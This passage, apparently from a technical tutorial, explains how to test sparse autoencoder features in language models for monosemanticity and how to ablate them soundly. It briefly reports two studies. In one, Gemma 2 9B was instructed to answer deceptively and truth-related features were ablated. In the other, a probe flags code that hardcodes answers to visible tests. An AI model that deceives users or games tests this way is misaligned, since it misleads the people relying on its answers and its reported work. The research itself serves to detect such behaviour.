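| 20 and 0 | 190 | 0 | 0.80 |
| 19 and 1 | 171 | 19 | 0.74 |
| 18 and 2 | 154 | 36 | 0.69 |
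| 10 and 10 | 90 | 100 | 0.48 |

For the 18 to 2 split, the mean is (154 × 0.8 + 36 × 0.2) / 190 = 0.69. A feature that fires for one slightly broader topic, with a similarity of 0.69 between every pair of texts, would get the same score. A tester therefore can't tell from the mean alone which feature fires for a second, unrelated concept on a tenth of its texts.

Weighting by activation can make this worse. If the two minority texts activate the feature only a fifth as strongly as the others, the weighted mean is 0.77, almost the score of a feature with one topic. That may be acceptable to someone who cares only about strong firings, but a second meaning is most likely to go unnoticed in weak ones.

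Computing each text's average similarity to the rest makes the outliers easy to spot. In the 18 to 2 split, the average is 0.74 for each text in the majority and 0.23 for each of the other two. The sample also has to contain the second meaning. If that meaning accounts for 10% of firings, a random sample of 20 texts has a 12% chance of missing it. If it accounts for 5%, the chance is 36%.

A more thorough approach is to group the texts before judging them, as Kopf and colleagues (2025) do in *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM*. For each feature, they take 1,000 excerpts from the top 1% by average activation, sort them into five clusters by their embeddings, and have Gemini 1.5 Pro label each cluster. The feature's score is the average similarity between the five labels, and a low score indicates polysemanticity. They found that a GPT-2 XL neuron that OpenAI's researchers had considered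 possibly monosemantic responds to quantities, personal experiences and indefinite articles.

Multi-concept labels are useful because they show a feature's other meanings, which a single number can't do. But the monosemanticity score depends on the labels being right, and for SAE features they mostly were not. Kopf and colleagues had a model write texts to fit each label and measured how well the feature's activation separated these from ordinary text. The best of the five labels reached an AUROC of only 0.57 for SAE features in GPT-2 Small and 0.54 for those in a Gemma model (0.5 is chance), compared with 0.85 for GPT-2 XL neurons. Yet the Gemma features had the highest monosemanticity scores of all the features tested. Those scores are weak evidence that the features fire for one concept, because five vague labels will resemble each other whatever the feature does.

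### A single word in unrelated contexts

Embedding similarity can also be low for a feature that fires for one concept. *ScopeSAE* (2026) shows a feature that fires on "Mr", "Ms", "Dr" and the periods that follow titles. Its strongest examples include a plea for an impartial decision and a sentence about the imam of a mosque. The texts as a whole are unrelated, but the pattern is obvious from the tokens on which the feature fires.

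If every pair of such texts has a similarity of 0.2, the feature scores 0.20, while a feature split evenly between two unrelated topics scores 0.48. A tester who ranks features by embedding similarity would therefore reject a feature with a very simple meaning and keep one with two meanings.

It is easy to check whether a feature fires for only a few specific tokens. *Tokenized SAEs* (2025) runs each token in the vocabulary through the model with only a start-of-text marker before it, and records which features fire strongly. If only a few tokens activate a feature strongly, it probably represents those tokens. EleutherAI's software instead checks the texts on which a feature fires, and flags the feature if its top activations fall on no more than 20 distinct tokens.

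The check should cover the whole vocabulary, not only common tokens such as punctuation and "the". *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) reports that in the first layer of GPT-2 Small, 66.5% of single-token features belonged to tokens ranked between 1,000th and 10,000th by frequency, and only 5.7% to the thousand most common.

A feature can pass this check and still cover several concepts, because one word can have several meanings. A feature that fires on every "bank" has a single trigger but covers both rivers and finance. *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words* (2025) tests for this with sentences that use an ambiguous word in the same sense or in different senses. Ideally, the word's most active feature changes when, and only when, the sense changes. This test needs a list of senses, so it still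 relies on stated concepts. Whether the "bank" feature should pass depends on whether the tester cares about words or meanings.

### Coherence of the model's own activations

Similarity scores also depend on the embedding model. In some models, nearly all vectors point in roughly the same direction, which makes any two inputs look alike. *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence* (Filus and Pokuciński, 2026) reports an average similarity between images of 0.07 in the vision model DINOv3, 0.33 in BLIP2 and 0.52 in CLIP. A score of 0.55 would therefore be close to the average for unrelated images in CLIP, but far above it in DINOv3. The monosemanticity scores of SAE features followed the same order and were highest in CLIP.

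Their alternative, the Tversky Monosemanticity Score (TMS), replaces the embedding model with the SAE itself. It describes each input by the set of features that are active on it, where a feature counts as active if it exceeds its average activation in training. For two inputs with active sets A and B, the similarity is

|A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|,

the number of features they share divided by the number active on either. If one image activates features for wings, beaks and sky, and another activates wings, beaks and branches, they share two features out of four, and their similarity is 0.5. A feature's TMS is the average similarity over up to 1,000 random pairs of inputs on which it is active.

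A concept usually appears in a typical context, so a feature for birds' wings will tend to be active along with features for beaks and feathers, whereas a feature with several meanings will be active with different features in different contexts. For example, one DINOv3 SAE feature that fired on a mixture of animals, textures, boats and food had a TMS of only 0.05, while its embedding score was about 0.3. The two measures mostly agreed for DINOv3, with a rank correlation above 0.75 in 16 of 18 SAEs. Agreement varied more for CLIP, as one would expect if CLIP's geometry distorts the embedding scores.

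Filus and Pokuciński tested TMS only on images, and it may be less reliable on text. A feature for "Mr" has no typical context, so its TMS would be low, just as its embedding similarity is. The score also depends on the rest of the dictionary. If a larger SAE splits "feathers" into ten narrower features, two pictures of birds will share fewer active features, and the TMS of the wings feature will fall even though that feature behaves the same way. TMS is therefore safer for comparing features within one SAE than for comparing SAEs of different sizes.

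### Finding the odd one out

In an odd-one-out test, a judge sees several texts on which the feature fires and one on which it does not, and has to find the intruder. Paulo and Belrose use four firing texts of 32 tokens, all from the same decile of activation strength, and take the intruder from texts that activate other features. They mark the firing tokens, and mark random tokens in the intruder so that the judge can't identify it by its lack of marks. A judge who guesses at random is right 20% of the time.

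The researchers did the test themselves on 105 features from SAEs for SmolLM2, a small language model, and found the intruder 64% of the time. On the strongest firings, they were right 78% of the time. A third of the features scored above 80%, and about one in seven scored below 30%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores for the same features had a correlation of 0.83 with the researchers' scores, so a language model can do most of the judging. Llama 3.1 8B's correlation was much lower, at 0.52.

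The test works well for single-word features because the judge can see which tokens are marked. If "Mr" is marked in four texts and "river" in one, the judge can easily tell that one from the others, whatever the texts are about.

The test is more forgiving of polysemantic features than its scores suggest. Consider a feature that fires equally often for two unrelated topics, and a judge who always recognizes when two texts share a topic. There are 16 equally likely ways to draw four texts from two topics:

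- In 2 of them, all four texts share a topic, and the intruder is obvious.
- In 6, there are two texts on each topic. The intruder is the only text without a partner, so the judge finds it again.
- In 8, three texts share a topic and the fourth is alone. The judge has to guess between that text and the intruder, and is right half the time.

The expected score is (2 + 6 + 4) / 16 = 75%, which is higher than the human average on real features. If the topics are split 90 to 10 instead, the expected score is 85%. A high score therefore shows that the texts the feature fires on form one or more recognizable groups, but not that they form only one.

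If the judge keeps wrongly choosing the same few firing texts as the intruder, those texts probably belong to a second meaning. A tester should therefore use each firing text in several different sets of four and record which text the judge chooses each time.

Paulo and Belrose also used the method to check whether a feature means the same thing at every strength. They drew five texts from one feature's firings, four from one decile of strength and one from another. When the four came from the top decile and the other from the bottom, Llama 3.1 70B found the odd one 51% of the time. If most features were on or off for a single concept, it should have been right about 20% of the time. When most of the texts came from weak firings, the model did no better than chance. Some features may represent a matter of degree, such as how angry a text is, but that would not explain this second result.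 As with label scores, a tester should run the odd-one-out test in every decile.

### Tests that start from a stated concept

When the tester already has texts sorted into classes, it is possible to measure how differently the feature behaves on each class. Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2026) do this in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*. For each of k classes, they estimate the distribution pᵢ of the feature's activations on texts of that class. Let M be the average of these distributions, and let H be entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is. The separability score is

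√( [H(M) − (H(p₁) + … + H(p_k)) / k] / log₂ k ).

The score is 0 if the feature behaves identically on every class and 1 if its activations on different classes never overlap. On news articles in four classes (world, sports, business and science), the average score was 0.37 for the neurons of Gemma 2 2B, 0.65 for an SAE with 16,000 features and 0.71 for one with 65,000. The SAEs also scored higher than the neurons on the other four datasets.

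These numbers are evidence that SAE features distinguish known classes better than neurons do, but they don't show that the features fire for one concept. Suppose a feature fires at strengths of 10 to 20 on sports articles and 40 to 50 on business articles. The distributions don't overlap, so the score for these two classes is a perfect 1, even though the feature fires for both. Fereidouni and colleagues accept this and argue that a neuron with clearly separate activation distributions may still count as monosemantic. That makes sense if you read the exact activation, but not if you only want to know what the feature's firing means.

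The score is 1 for any feature whose activations all belong to a single class. SAE features fire rarely, and one that fired on just a few texts could easily have hit only one class by luck, which may account for part of the larger SAE's advantage. The score also can't separate concepts within a class. A feature that fires on both tennis results and the names of racehorses scores 1 if both belong to "sports".

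Purity starts from a single concept. In the version by Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *FADE*, a language model rates texts as not expressing the concept, partly expressing it or clearly expressing it. The tester discards the middle group, ranks the rest by the feature's activation, and computes the average precision. This is the precision at the position of each text that fits, averaged over those texts. For example, take a feature with the proposed concept "ferry timetables" and eight texts:

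| Rank by activation | Fits the concept | Precision down to this rank |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 1/1 = 1.00 |
| 2 | Yes | 2/2 = 1.00 |
| 3 | No | |
| 4 | Yes | 3/4 = 0.75 |
| 5 | No | |
| 6 | No | |
| 7 | Yes | 4/7 = 0.57 |
| 8 | No | |

The average precision is (1.00 + 1.00 + 0.75 + 0.57) / 4 = 0.83. If the last text, which doesn't fit, moved to the top, the average precision would fall to 0.57. Unrelated texts therefore lower the score most when their activations are strong, which is useful because these texts are the clearest sign of a second meaning.

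If the eight texts were in random order, the average precision would be about 0.62, because half of them fit the concept, so a score of 0.83 is less impressive than it looks. In a long list, the score for a random order is close to the share of texts that fit, so a purity score is hard to interpret without that share. Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) found in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* that the purity score also depends heavily on which examples the tester draws.

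Purity is usually measured against the feature's label, which makes it another test of the label. Low purity can mean that the feature has several meanings or that the label describes its one meaning badly. High purity doesn't establish monosemanticity either, because the knitting feature would pass. Puri and colleagues say that their framework allows a feature to encode entirely unrelated topics, as long as the description covers all of them.

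### How finely to cut the concepts

All these tests assume that two texts either express the same concept or don't, but the answer depends on how finely one divides concepts. Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024) compared two SAEs for GPT-2 Small in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*. One was trained in the usual way, and the other to preserve the model's later activations and output. The first had separate features for "led by", "goes by", "Directed by" and "step-by-step", while the second had features that fired on "by" or "from" in many contexts. A feature for "by" fires for one concept if we count each word as a concept, but for many if we count each use of a word separately.

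How similar texts must be to count as one concept depends on the method, though testers often don't notice this. In embedding similarity, it depends on what the embedding model learned to treat as alike. In separability, it depends on the list of classes, and in an odd-one-out test, on the intruder. If the intruder is a random text, four different uses of "by" clearly belong together. But if the firing texts are three cases of "led by" and one of "step-by-step", and the intruder is a "by" on which the feature did not fire, the judge may choose "step-by-step". The tester should therefore decide in advance how fine a distinction matters for the intended use, choose intruders to match, and report where they came from. Someone detecting medical advice may not care whether a feature mixes cardiology with dentistry, but someone studying how a model chooses a drug dose probably would.

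The corpus matters too, because a narrow one can make almost any feature or neuron seem to fire for a single concept. The best-known example predates SAEs. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues looked for the sentences that most strongly activated individual neurons in BERT, an early language model. For neuron 221, the top sentences from each corpus suggested a different simple concept. Those from the website Quora were questions about the meaning of songs, those from Wikipedia described historical events and began with dates, and those from novels were about people taking documents, business cards or a walkie-talkie out of something.

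Annotators found a pattern in 80% of the sets of top sentences for randomly chosen neurons, compared with 14% of random sets of sentences. But each neuron had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across four corpora. Random directions in the model's activation space also produced patterns about as often as neurons did (82%). Bolukbasi and colleagues propose that each corpus occupies its own region of the space, and that nearby sentences within a region tend to be similar. The sentences furthest along any direction would therefore come from a small area and resemble each other.

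SAE features should be somewhat less prone to this illusion. A BERT neuron has some activation on every sentence, so it always has a top ten, whereas an SAE feature is zero on most texts and may not fire in a given corpus at all. But a feature that fires on song titles and on historical dates will still look monosemantic to someone who tests it only on Quora questions. A tester should pool firing texts from several corpora before computing similarity. If the score is high within each corpus but low in the pool, the feature probably has several meanings.

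### Features that carry most of the activation

After scoring individual features, researchers usually average the scores to describe the whole SAE. An ordinary average gives every feature equal weight, but features differ enormously in how much they are used. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, define a feature's dominance on a token as its share of all feature activation there:

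ρᵢ(x) = |fᵢ(x)| / (|f₁(x)| + |f₂(x)| + … + |f_F(x)|).

A feature's dominance on a token is its share of the total feature activation, so if three features fire with strengths 6, 3 and 1, their dominance is 60%, 30% and 10%. Its mean dominance is the average over all tokens, including those where it doesn't fire. Across several hundred SAEs with 4,000 to 131,000 features, the ten most frequently firing features accounted for a median of 7.8% of the activation on a token, and in some SAEs for more than 30%. A random sample of 100 features from an SAE with 16,000 would include none of those ten about 94% of the time.

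Dominance-Aware Monosemanticity Evaluation (DAME) divides the features into four equal groups by mean dominance and samples 20 from each. Dominance affects only the sampling and how results are grouped, not any feature's score. For each sampled feature, a language model writes a label of at most 15 words based on the 20 texts that activate the feature most strongly. Using only this label, the model then ranks three new texts by how strongly they should activate the feature, where one has high activation, one medium and one low. The feature's score is the share of these rankings that are entirely correct, and random guessing would get one in six right.

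In more than 600 SAEs, the most dominant quarter of features scored 61.8% on average, and the rest scored 64.1%. This small gap appeared in 65% of the SAEs and is very unlikely to be due to chance. It was larger in some designs. In Top-k SAEs, the most dominant quarter scored 59.2% and the other three about 64% each. In BatchTopK SAEs, which apply the limit on active features to a whole batch of tokens, scores rose steadily from 61.5% in the most dominant quarter to 69.9% in the least dominant. Gated and JumpReLU SAEs showed no significant gap, possibly because these particular SAEs had very many features active at once. On average, the gap persisted when Zhang and Wang allowed longer labels, used other language models, or compared only features that fire about equally often.

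DAME does not test monosemanticity directly, because it relies on a written label. Zhang and Wang acknowledge that a good score does not identify every concept a feature responds to, or show how many there are. A dominant feature could score badly because it fires for several concepts, or because its one concept is hard to describe in 15 words. The better evidence for the first explanation comes from artificial data, where the true concepts are known and no label is needed. Zhang and Wang trained 105 SAEs on activations built from 128 invented concepts, and compared each feature's correlation with its best-matching concept to its correlation with the second best. In 71 of the SAEs, this difference was significantly smaller for the most dominant quarter of features, so those features were less clearly tied to a single concept.

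Dominant features also had more near-duplicates, which Zhang and Wang defined as features whose decoder directions have a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. In the median SAE, features in the most dominant quarter had 1.64 times as many near-duplicates as the average active feature. In one near-duplicate pair, from an SAE for the language model Pythia-160M, one feature fired on "the" and the other on possessives such as "whose". Their decoder directions had a similarity of 0.74. They fired 316 and 57 times in the sample, but only 7 times together.

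Both of these features could easily get full marks on a test of the texts they fire on, since each has a clear trigger. The test would not show that they add nearly the same thing to the model's activations, because what a feature adds depends on the decoder. Anyone relying on an SAE as a whole should therefore score its dominant features separately and check them for near-duplicates. A feature's large share of the activation does not prove that it has a large effect on the output.

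## Testing whether the model uses the feature: ablation

The first two tests don't use the model's output. Ablation is the most direct way to test whether that output depends on a feature, and it takes one subtraction. Most mistakes come from using the wrong baseline, measuring the wrong change in the output, or concluding too much when you see no effect.

### Removing a feature step by step

1. Collect texts on which the feature fires, and note every token position where it does.
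2. Run the model normally and save its output.
3. Run the model again, and at each of those positions replace the activation vector x with x − fᵢ(x)dᵢ.
4. Let the later layers continue from there, and save the new output.
5. Compare the two outputs for each text.
6. Do the same with control features that fire about as often and as strongly.

Removing a feature at a position where it doesn't fire changes nothing, because fᵢ(x) is zero there, so the choice of positions matters. Elimadi (2026), in *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way*, tested versions of GPT-2 Small on sentences that end with one of two names. An early version of the test removed features only at the last token, where the model predicts the name. Of the 100 features with the highest attributions, 98 never fired there and would have scored zero, because they mostly act on the names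 earlier in the sentence. Elimadi then removed each feature at every task-relevant position where it fired, which made all 100 testable.

An effect of exactly zero is therefore a reason to check the test before drawing a conclusion. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) describes another case, where an intervention on a toy model had an effect of exactly 0.0. The code had pushed a feature in the wrong direction, into a range where the model's final ReLU cut off the change.

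*What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) also defines mean ablation, which replaces the activation fᵢ(x) with a reference average rᵢ instead of zero, and so changes x to x + (rᵢ − fᵢ(x))dᵢ. Most SAE features are inactive on most tokens, so zero is a normal value for them. But if a feature fires on nearly every token, setting it to zero would put the model in an unusual state, so the average is safer.

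### Keeping the SAE's own error out of the result

Write e for the reconstruction error, so that x = x̂ + e, and let F(x) be the model's output when the activation vector at the SAE's layer is x. There are two sound ways to measure the effect of removing feature i:

Error kept: F(x − fᵢdᵢ) − F(x)

Two reconstructions: F(x̂ − fᵢdᵢ) − F(x̂)

In both cases, the two runs differ only by the feature's contribution. Many programs encode x, set the feature to zero and decode, which gives x̂ − fᵢdᵢ. Adding the reconstruction error e back gives x − fᵢdᵢ, the same vector as in step 3. Comparing a run on x̂ − fᵢdᵢ with the model's normal run on x is a mistake, because the two differ by the reconstruction error as well as the feature's contribution.

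The earlier example of an SAE feature shows how much this can matter. The activation vector was (3, 1), and the feature fired with strength 2, adding (1.6, 1.2). Suppose that no other feature fires, so the error is (1.4, −0.2), and that the model's output is three times the vector's first number minus four times its second. The feature then contributes 3 × 1.6 − 4 × 1.2 = 0 to the output, so the model does not use it.

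| Comparison | Before | After | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error kept | (3, 1), output 5 | (1.4, −0.2), output 5 | 0 |
| Two reconstructions | (1.6, 1.2), output 0 | (0, 0), output 0 | 0 |
| Mixed, which is wrong | (3, 1), output 5 | (0, 0), output 0 | −5 |

The mixed comparison includes the whole effect of the error in the feature's measured effect. It would do the same for every other feature of this SAE, making them all look important.

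The two sound methods agree here because the output is a weighted sum, but they can differ in a real model. Keeping the error better measures what the model does in ordinary processing, because it starts from the model's real state. Comparing two reconstructions leaves e out of both runs, so if e contains the same information as the feature, the feature will look more important than it is.

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) found an extreme case of this in *Decodability is Not Causality*. They studied a probe that uses Qwen3-8B's activations to distinguish correct code from code that hardcodes the answers to visible tests. Only 26% of the probe's margin was in the SAE's reconstruction, and the other 74% was in the error. When they removed the 50 features that contributed most to the probe, 32.7% of its predictions flipped on the reconstruction, but only 2.1% flipped on the real activations.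 They measured the probe's predictions rather than the model's output, but a model's later layers could use the error in the same way.

### KL divergence, logit differences and flipped answers

The most general measure of change is the KL divergence between the model's next-token probabilities before ablation, p, and after it, p′:

KL(p‖p′) = Σ p(t) · log(p(t) / p′(t)),

where the sum runs over every token t in the vocabulary. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. The KL divergence is zero if the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise.

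The other two common measures need a task with known answers. The logit difference is the logit of the right answer minus that of a wrong one, where a logit is the score the model gives a token before it turns scores into probabilities. The flip rate is the share of prompts on which the model's preferred answer changes.

| Measure | What it needs | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| KL divergence | Any text | Whether the change matters for a task, and in which direction it goes |
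| Change in logit difference | A right and a wrong answer | Changes to all other tokens |
| Flip rate | A set of possible answers | Any change too small to reverse the answer |

These measures can rank two effects in opposite orders. Suppose a model gives "True" 52% and "False" 48%, and ablation swaps these figures. The answer changes, but the KL divergence is only 0.003 nats. On another prompt, ablation lowers "True" from 99% to 70%. The answer stays the same, though the KL divergence is 0.31 nats, about a hundred times as large, and the logit difference falls by 3.7.

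When Liu and Deng removed features whose decoder directions line up with recognisable tokens, the median KL divergence was between 0.02 and 0.38 nats, depending on the model and layer. For other features that fired on the same prompt, it was 0.0001 to 0.005 nats. Effects are usually much smaller when a feature has not been picked for its link to particular tokens. In Elimadi's name task, the median for the 100 features with the highest attributions was only about 0.001 nats, while the top tenth started at roughly 0.01 to 0.02. An average over such features mostly reflects a few large values, so the median and the top tenth are worth reporting separately.

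A logit difference also has a sign, which KL divergence lacks. Guo and colleagues give an example in which Gemma 2 9B completes "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Removing one feature raised the probability of "Turkish" from 0.349 to 0.403, so the feature had been making the right answer less likely. Removing another feature, which a statistical method had ranked highest, barely changed the probability, even though it altered the activations four times as much. KL divergence would show that removing the first feature has a larger effect, but not that it makes the right answer more likely.

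Reports should also state where they measure logits. Gemma 2 compresses its logits before computing probabilities. Hoang and colleagues found that an ablation's effect measured after compression differed by up to 1.44 logits from the effect measured before it, and they used the values from before compression.

### Why gradients cannot estimate KL divergence

Running the model once per feature is expensive, so researchers often estimate effects from gradients. One backward pass gives the slope of the output with respect to every activation, and multiplying the slope by the change in activation gives an estimate for every feature at once. For the log-probability F of an answer, the estimated effect of removing feature i at one position is

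−fᵢ(x) · (dᵢ · ∇F(x)).

This works fairly well. Guo and colleagues compared such estimates with real ablations in four combinations of model and SAE. When the ablation had any effect, the estimate had the right sign in 91–97% of cases.

The same gradient method always fails for KL divergence. Let K(s) be the KL divergence between the model's output distributions before and after removing a share s of the feature's contribution, so that s = 0 is the unaltered model and s = 1 is full ablation. K(0) is zero because the two distributions are identical, and K(s) is never negative, so the curve has its minimum at s = 0 and its slope there is zero. The gradient estimate for full ablation is therefore K(0) + K′(0) · 1 = 0, however much the output depends on the feature.

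The curve's bend does contain information. If a model is undecided between two answers and full ablation shifts their logit difference by 1, the KL divergence is 0.120 nats. Removing half of the feature shifts the difference by 0.5 and gives 0.031 nats, about a quarter as much. For small changes, KL divergence grows with the square of the change, and one can estimate it as

KL ≈ ½ · Δxᵀ G Δx,

where Δx is the change in the activations and G is the Fisher information matrix, which describes how strongly the output probabilities respond to small changes in each direction. *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* (2026) tested this on 303 ablations in an SAE for the model Pythia-410M. The estimate had a rank correlation of 0.997 with the measured KL divergence. That is one SAE, and a rank correlation shows that the order is right rather than the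 size, but it makes this formula a reasonable way to shortlist features for real ablation.

A gradient-based ranking of features for a task has to include each feature's activation, as the first formula does. Otherwise it may rank a feature highly because the output is very sensitive to it, even though the feature hardly ever fires and ablating it would remove little. In the experiment described below, Tiwari and colleagues ranked features by the gradient alone, and removing the top 16 flipped only 5.4% of answers.

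### Controls that fire as often and as strongly

Removing any vector from the activations changes the output a little, and removing a longer vector usually changes it more. In the 303 ablations just mentioned, the feature's activation strength alone had a rank correlation of 0.896 with the KL divergence. Ablating a strongly firing feature will therefore usually change the output more than ablating a randomly chosen one, even if there is nothing special about what the feature represents. Controls have to match the feature in how often and how strongly they fire on the test texts.

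Hoang and colleagues did this for small sets of features in Gemma 2 2B. They used four tasks: copying the word that followed an earlier sequence, matching trigger words to labels given in the prompt, applying rules about invented creatures, and translating single words. For each task, they selected the 4 to 78 features that were active in at least 90% of cases, removed them together at the last token of the prompt, and kept the reconstruction error. They then removed 20 control sets of the same size, with similar firing frequency and strength. All test prompts were ones that the intact model got right, so accuracy started at 100%. The table shows accuracy after removing the selected features, with the average for the control sets in brackets. (Matryoshka SAEs nest smaller dictionaries inside larger ones.)

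| Task | ReLU SAE | Top-k SAE | Matryoshka SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | 95.7% (98.3%) | 65.1% (95.7%) | 64.3% (95.8%) |
| Matching words to labels | 76.5% (93.4%) | 18.4% (93.6%) | 19.9% (94.7%) |
| Applying invented rules | 71.3% (94.4%) | 47.1% (95.7%) | 17.9% (92.1%) |
| Translating | 89.9% (98.7%) | 72.9% (98.2%) | 66.0% (97.5%) |

Ablating the selected features hurt performance more than ablating the controls in all twelve cases. The controls matter most for interpreting the smallest effect, a 4.3-point drop in copying accuracy in the ReLU SAE. Ablating the controls lowered accuracy by 1.7 points, so only about 2.6 points of the drop depend on which features were removed. These results are for whole sets of features, and a set can matter even if some of its features do nothing.

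Suitable controls for a single feature are other features that fire on the same tokens and add a vector of similar length. About 20 controls is the minimum, because a feature that is no different from its 20 controls still has a 1 in 21 chance, just under 5%, of having the largest effect. Screening thousands of features requires many more controls or a statistical correction for the number of tests.

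### Truth features that do not affect the answer

In their main experiment, Tiwari and colleagues used ablation to separate features that only carry information from features that affect the output. They instructed Gemma 2 9B to answer deceptively, gave it factual statements, and recorded whether it answered "True" or "False". They also had a probe that classified the statements as true or false from the model's activations with almost perfect accuracy. They wanted to know whether the model also used the features the probe relied on to produce its answer.

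One study ranked all 16,384 features of an SAE twice, first by how well each feature's decoder direction aligned with a probe, and then by how sensitive the logit difference between "True" and "False" was to the feature. The two top-100 lists shared 12 features, and lists of other lengths overlapped by 11% to 14%. Chance would have produced less than one shared feature in the top 100, so the rankings are related, but most of the features that align best with the probe are not among those to which the output is most sensitive.

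They then removed three kinds of features. Removing 16 features that were on both lists flipped 13% of the answers, and removing 54 flipped 27%. Removing features that ranked high only for the probe flipped 6%, and removing random features flipped 1%. The model still answered "True" or "False" every time, so the flips were not a sign that it had broken down. The size of the change can't explain the difference either. The 16 features best aligned with the probe made up 13.9% of the activation vector's length, compared with 5.7% for the 16 features on both lists, but removing the probe-aligned features flipped only half as many answers.

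The 27% figure is the most favourable. When Tiwari and colleagues chose the features using half of the statements and tested them on the other half, the shared features flipped 12.2% of answers and the probe-only features 8.5%. The shared features still had the larger effect, but the gap was much smaller. The 1% for random features is a weak comparison because those sets matched the others only in size. Most features in an SAE are inactive on any given token, so removing 16 at random often changes nothing.

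For the shared features, the average KL divergence was only 0.11 nats. This figure appears to be for the set of 16, whose ablation flipped about 12% of answers. Tiwari and colleagues reasonably took the low value as a sign that the ablation had left the rest of the model's predictions largely intact. But a tester who looked only at KL divergence might have dismissed these features despite the flipped answers. The average can be low because most prompts barely change, and a small change in probabilities can reverse a close decision.

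Ablation changed 86 of the 800 answers from "True" to "False" and 4 from "False" to "True", so the shared features had been supporting the answer "True". Removing them lowered the model's accuracy from 40% to 33% and did not make it more honest. The ablation flipped 24% of answers about Spanish–English translations but none about the classes of animals. The researchers suspect that the model's initial preference on the animal statements was too strong for a small ablation to reverse. If so, a logit difference would still have shown an effect.

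Removing more features did not always have a larger effect. The flip rate rose to 31% with 96 shared features removed, then fell to 10% with all 126 removed, because the lowest-ranked features pushed the answer the other way. The result for one set size can therefore be misleading, so it is better to report the flip rate across set sizes.

### When something else can do the same job

An ablation that has no effect is harder to interpret than one that has a clear effect. Suppose two features both carry the information that a text is in French, and the later layers need only one of them. Removing either feature alone changes nothing, but removing both ruins the prediction. Someone who tests one feature at a time would wrongly conclude that the model uses neither.

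*From Correlation to Cause* tested GPT-2 Small on completing sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the park, John gave a book to", where the right answer is "Mary". An SAE trained on such sentences had features that fired when a particular name was the answer. Removing one of these features lowered the logit difference by an average of 0.67 on sentences with that name as the answer, and had almost no effect on others. But with the fifteen most selective features removed together, the model still got 98% of the sentences right. The paper concludes that the network has redundant pathways and that the features contribute to the answer without being necessary.

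The features may be redundant, but these numbers are weak evidence of that. The model normally prefers the right name by about 3.7 logits, so a loss of 0.67 still leaves a margin of about 3. The ten features that the paper lists individually also belong to ten different names. If the answer is "Mary", removing all ten takes away one feature for "Mary" and nine that have little to do with the sentence. With 16 names in the test and no redundancy, the average loss should be about 10/16 × 0.67 = 0.42 logits, which is close to the measured 0.39. A test for redundancy would need to remove all the features for a single name together and check whether the loss is larger than the sum of their separate effects.

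Other studies give better evidence that ablating a single feature can fail to show that the model uses it. *Many Are My Names* (2026), a study of the personas of AI assistants, found in a preliminary check that removing one feature rarely changed the behaviour the researchers already knew it was tied to. They switched to steering, which adds signal and so still works when other features carry the same information. In *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, removing features for single words lowered the word's logit in 178 of 208 combinations of model, SAE and layer. But in the LlamaScope family of SAEs, the word returned to within twice its original rank among the model's predictions 96–98% of the time. The average effect was 0.52 logits for numbers and 0.22 for function words, but only 0.06 for ordinary nouns, where 13% of features had an effect of more than 0.1.

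An SAE can spread a concept over many features, which is one source of redundancy. Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, generated sentences with known tense, voice, sentiment and subject area, and trained probes to recognise these from limited numbers of SAE features. The probes kept improving until they had at least ten features per concept. Removing only one of these features may therefore have little effect.

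The near-duplicates that Zhang and Wang found cause a related problem when they fire in different contexts, which the researchers call feature sharding. An SAE might have one feature for colour in sentences with gendered language and another for colour elsewhere. These features seldom fire together, so one cannot make up for the loss of the other on the same token. But removing the first feature from all texts about colour will have a small average effect, because it does not fire in most of them. This is another reason to measure the effect only where the feature fires.

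The model itself can also compensate. Elimadi's review of earlier work describes how later layers sometimes restore part of what an ablation removed, for instance because they rescale the remaining activations or because they erase less of what earlier layers wrote. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) makes use of this self-repair. It removes the main components for a task and looks for others that had seemed unimportant but now matter. The same method works for SAE features. The effect of feature j once feature i is gone is

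F(x − fᵢdᵢ − fⱼdⱼ) − F(x − fᵢdᵢ).

If this effect is clearly larger than the effect of removing feature j alone, each feature can partly replace the other. Testing all pairs is rarely practical, since 300 features active on one token form 44,850 pairs. The most promising pairs fire on the same tokens and have similar decoder directions. The controls must also be pairs, because removing two features usually does more damage than removing one.

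### Effects that change with the context

Removing the same feature can have a large effect in one kind of sentence and almost none in another. *From Correlation to Cause* retested its name features on sentences with a different structure, such as "After Mary and John arrived at the park, it was John who handed a book to". The features fired almost as strongly as before, but the average effect of removing one fell from 0.89 to 0.42 logits. (The 0.89 comes from a different batch of sentences than the 0.67 above.) For the "Mary" feature, the effect fell only from 0.92 to 0.74, but for the "Sid" feature it fell from 0.85 to 0.08. An ablation result therefore applies to the kind of text it was measured on.

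Hoang and colleagues developed Feature-Effect Geometry Analysis (FEGA) to study this variation. They remove the same feature in up to 64 contexts, using the comparison between two reconstructions, and record how the logit of every token in the vocabulary changes, which gives one vector per context. They then scale the vectors to the same length and compute the average cosine similarity between pairs. A value near 1 means that removing the feature has the same kind of effect in every context. A low value has several possible causes, so they also check whether the effects point in two opposite directions, form several clusters, or stay within a few dimensions.

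Hoang and colleagues expected different results for two kinds of features. A *value-like* feature represents fixed information, such as the fact that Paris is in France. A *pointer-like* feature supports an operation on whatever the prompt contains, such as copying a word. Removing a copying feature should make "apple" less likely in one prompt and "car" less likely in another. The researchers took the pointer-like features from the four tasks above and the value-like features from a task about cities and their countries. The table gives totals across three SAEs and leaves out features with fewer than eight usable contexts.

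| Pattern of effects | Pointer-like | Value-like |
|---|---|---|
| One shared direction | 3 | 25 |
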